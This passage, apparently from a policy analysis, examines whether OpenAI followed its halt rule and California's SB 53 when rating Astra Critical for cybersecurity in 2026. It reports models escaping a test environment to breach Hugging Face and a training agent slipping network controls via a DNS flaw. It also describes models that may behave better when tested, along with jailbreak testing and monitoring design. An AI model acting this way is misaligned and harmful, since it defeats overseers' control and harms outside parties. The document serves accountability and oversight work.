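The Midas Project alleged that one set of those safeguards was missing and that OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53, the Californian law that requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the allegedly missing safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. Later, in July, Fortune (2026) described them as protections for large-scale use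 inside the company.

OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests, and the company's experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed that the model lacked it. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

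The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disputed that the rule was unclear.

Even if OpenAI read the disputed rule correctly, the dispute is a bad sign for the halt rule. OpenAI settled an ambiguity in its own favour, in a document it published with the model the disputed rule was meant to govern. It could do the same with the undefined term "development" when a halt would be costly.

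California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the state does not appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, does accuse OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies, but that case arose from a cyberattack by OpenAI's models on another company, Hugging Face. The state brought it under unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

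### What California can enforce

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The law covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's policy does. Its threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

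California's AI safety law largely lets companies choose their own rules. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." So a duty to halt is enforceable only if a company includes one in the framework that the law covers, and the company can later remove it.

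Since May 2026, OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the Californian law. OpenAI says it overlaps "in some areas" with the Preparedness Framework. It also serves as the public summary of the safety framework required by the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. As Forlini describes it, OpenAI assigns each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories and takes the measures attached to that tier. This duty to rate models and apply safeguards differs from a duty to stop developing them.

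The halt rule is in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI has designated a newer document for legal purposes. To fine OpenAI for ignoring the rule, California would probably have to show that the newer document incorporates it or that OpenAI misled the public about following it. OpenAI has made the relationship between the two documents less clear by also calling the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach.

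In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had published no risk tiers for GPT-5.6, its preview version or Astra, all released after the new framework. The omission matters most for loss of control, one of the four categories, because the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent assessment. OpenAI again said that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the new framework explains how its existing practices fit the legal requirements, but this doesn't account for the missing tiers. OpenAI might argue that it assigned tiers without publishing them. A regulator could settle this by requesting documents, whereas the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute depended on an ability that OpenAI itself could not reliably measure.

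## August to December 2026: the first model at the Critical level

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, its next major model, might have reached Critical for cybersecurity, the level at which its policy requires a halt to development. The company paused some work on the model and continued the rest under tighter controls. It released Astra less than four weeks later.

### From the Hugging Face incident to the release

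OpenAI was already tightening its security because of a July incident that did not involve Astra. During an internal test of hacking ability, other OpenAI models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, as it explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

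Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The investigations that followed were voluntary, and their limited scope left important questions unanswered, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Over the next three months, OpenAI paused and resumed work several times.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
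| July | Began responding to the Hugging Face breach, after which it paused some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on Astra that fell short of new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause, said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, and announced a rewrite of its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
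| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent got past its network controls |

OpenAI published its warning about Astra the day after reaching that conclusion. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company listed new controls for the model, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and encryption of the weights. It paused only the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet these controls.

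OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks. It did not say when the pause began. By 18 August it was running smaller training jobs again, but "a significant number" of other jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

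OpenAI also described a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it generates, and refer anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI said the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

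### The evidence for the Critical rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, which OpenAI had rated High. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

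Experts then tried Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

These examples are narrower than the policy's definition, which refers to many critical systems, but OpenAI may have had more evidence than it announced. If it erred, it erred on the side of caution.

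### How good the safeguards were

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had to be satisfied that criminals could not use it for such attacks and that it would not carry them out unprompted. OpenAI tested for misuse with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but 8.5% is still high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and refusals are only one safeguard. OpenAI also uses separate programs to block dangerous exchanges, makes the model refuse more when an account looks risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. The refusal rate does not show how often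 an attack would get past all these safeguards.

OpenAI tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user by giving it extremely hard hacking tasks and leaving other systems within reach as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol took the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for the older model in what appears to be the same test. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. A model may, for example, recognise a test and behave better because of it. OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which weakens a safeguard the company relies on to catch problems that training misses.

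Some of the testing was independent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, both evaluated Astra's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). The institute also examined how easy the model is to monitor, according to OpenAI's system card. But OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were sufficient, and when it announced this on 1 September, it was still running its latest round of test attacks on them.

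### Did OpenAI halt development?

In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI wrote about pausing, delaying and slowing work, but never about halting it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, although the framework uses the word "halt".

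The two-week pause is weak evidence that OpenAI followed the rule. It covered only "certain training" for Astra, and on 1 September OpenAI attributed it to the Hugging Face incident, after which it needed better security regardless of Astra's rating. The longer hold on the large run affected future versions of Astra, not the one OpenAI was about to release.

OpenAI could argue that it never had to halt. The rule takes effect when a model reaches Critical, and until 1 September OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out. By the time it confirmed the rating, it believed it had adequate safeguards. But finishing the assessment did not make Astra more capable. Either the model was already Critical in early August, or the training that continued that month took it over the threshold, which is hardly better. OpenAI's argument would also let a company delay confirming a rating until its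 safeguards were ready, and another company might not disclose its suspicion in the meantime, as OpenAI did.

A better defence is that a halt is meant to prevent unsafe work, and OpenAI stopped the unsafe work. Stopping a training job that already ran on an isolated network under constant monitoring might not have made anyone safer. OpenAI moved safety research to the new systems first and used some of the smaller training runs to check its safeguards. It says the changes caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

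This defence is strongest against a model escaping during training. It is weaker against theft and misuse, because training in a secure cluster still produces a more capable model, which someone could later run elsewhere. It also assumes that the new controls met a Critical standard, but OpenAI had no such public standard on 7 August.

OpenAI listed controls in posts on 7 and 18 August, before the large run restarted. It did not set out what safeguards for a Critical cyber model must achieve until 1 September, four days after the restart. It said they must "robustly prevent" criminals from using the model for severe attacks and "rapidly detect and contain" dangerous actions by the model itself. Outsiders could not check whether safeguards met these aims, which did not specify, for example, what share of attacks the safeguards must stop or what kind of intruder the weights must be safe from.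 OpenAI may have had a more specific standard internally, since it wrote on 18 August that it had "defined" stronger security requirements. The halt rule does not require it to publish them.

The policy also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise risk during development. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards did so "for release". Its announcement includes no such conclusion about the training that had continued since 7 August.

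OpenAI carried out a partial halt. The rule as written required a full halt unless OpenAI had already specified a Critical standard when it first suspected that Astra had reached the threshold. Nothing OpenAI had published by then shows that it had specified one. Its conduct followed the purpose of the rule more closely than the wording.

### The rewrite of the framework

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, but on 18 August 2026 it wrote only that it "will evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. It gave no date and did not commit to finishing the update before releasing Astra. Two weeks later, it rated Astra under the existing version.

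OpenAI was apparently still using that version in mid-November. On 28 September, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". Its *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework from 7 October to 9 November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card*, which OpenAI published on 17 November for Astra's successor, uses the same three categories and two levels. If version 2 remains in force, the halt rule and the competitor clause do too. OpenAI's August announcement of the rewrite did not mention either.

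A possible replacement for the halt rule appears in the September post, where OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would produce a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Under the halt rule, OpenAI may train a model until it finds the model is Critical. If a safety case were required, OpenAI would have to justify the training beforehand, whatever the model's rating, so it would gain nothing by delaying the rating. That policy would be stricter, but OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and its guidelines "initial".

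### A second pause and the November statement

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in training got onto the internet by exploiting a flaw in the settings of DNS, the system that matches web names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, 日本時事新聞 reports, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August it had told staff to pause work within 30 minutes if they could not dismiss one of the most serious alarms. If this alarm was one of those, stopping the job took about five times the limit.

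OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. This came closer to a halt than anything it had announced in August, although the reason was a security failure, not a capability threshold. The episode also weakens the defence of OpenAI's conduct in August, because the new network controls still had a gap. Monitoring did catch the agent, as OpenAI had intended, and OpenAI has since built a central switch that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

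On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI divided a model's life into research, use by its own staff and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. The Beta had not made clear whether any limit applied to use by staff.

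OpenAI also says it may stop training a model or withhold it if there isn't enough evidence that it is safe, according to 日本時事新聞. It could therefore stop work on a model well below the Critical level. But this leaves more to OpenAI's judgement than the halt rule does, because the company doesn't have to stop when a model reaches any particular capability.

On 30 November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They accepted the need for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Such standards might reduce the competitive pressure behind the competitor clause. However, the Seoul commitments were also shared, and each company still set its own thresholds.

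### AI self-improvement

The halt rule also covers AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and does not mention self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, one level below the rating that requires a halt. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, below High. Both models are Critical for cybersecurity.

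It is unclear what result would lead OpenAI to rate a model Critical for self-improvement. The GPT-6.2 system card's table of contents lists tests for Critical ability in biology and cybersecurity, but for self-improvement it lists only tests for High ability and "additional informational assessments". OpenAI may have to decide this when a halt would already be expensive.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

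On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would work with it more closely than earlier testers had. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, which may be the one that restarted in August. METR will be able to sample saved versions of the model, the model's work during training and the monitoring records. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers.

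Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert human control and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

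Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought, transcripts from past training runs and safety case documents, and can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

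Altman had promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four agreements but argued that they fall well short of that promise. Transluce confirms that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the separate White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible.

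Under its terms, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is especially important for the pledge to halt development because models still in development are usually used only internally. If Transluce found such a model too dangerous to train further, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full report, but not the public.
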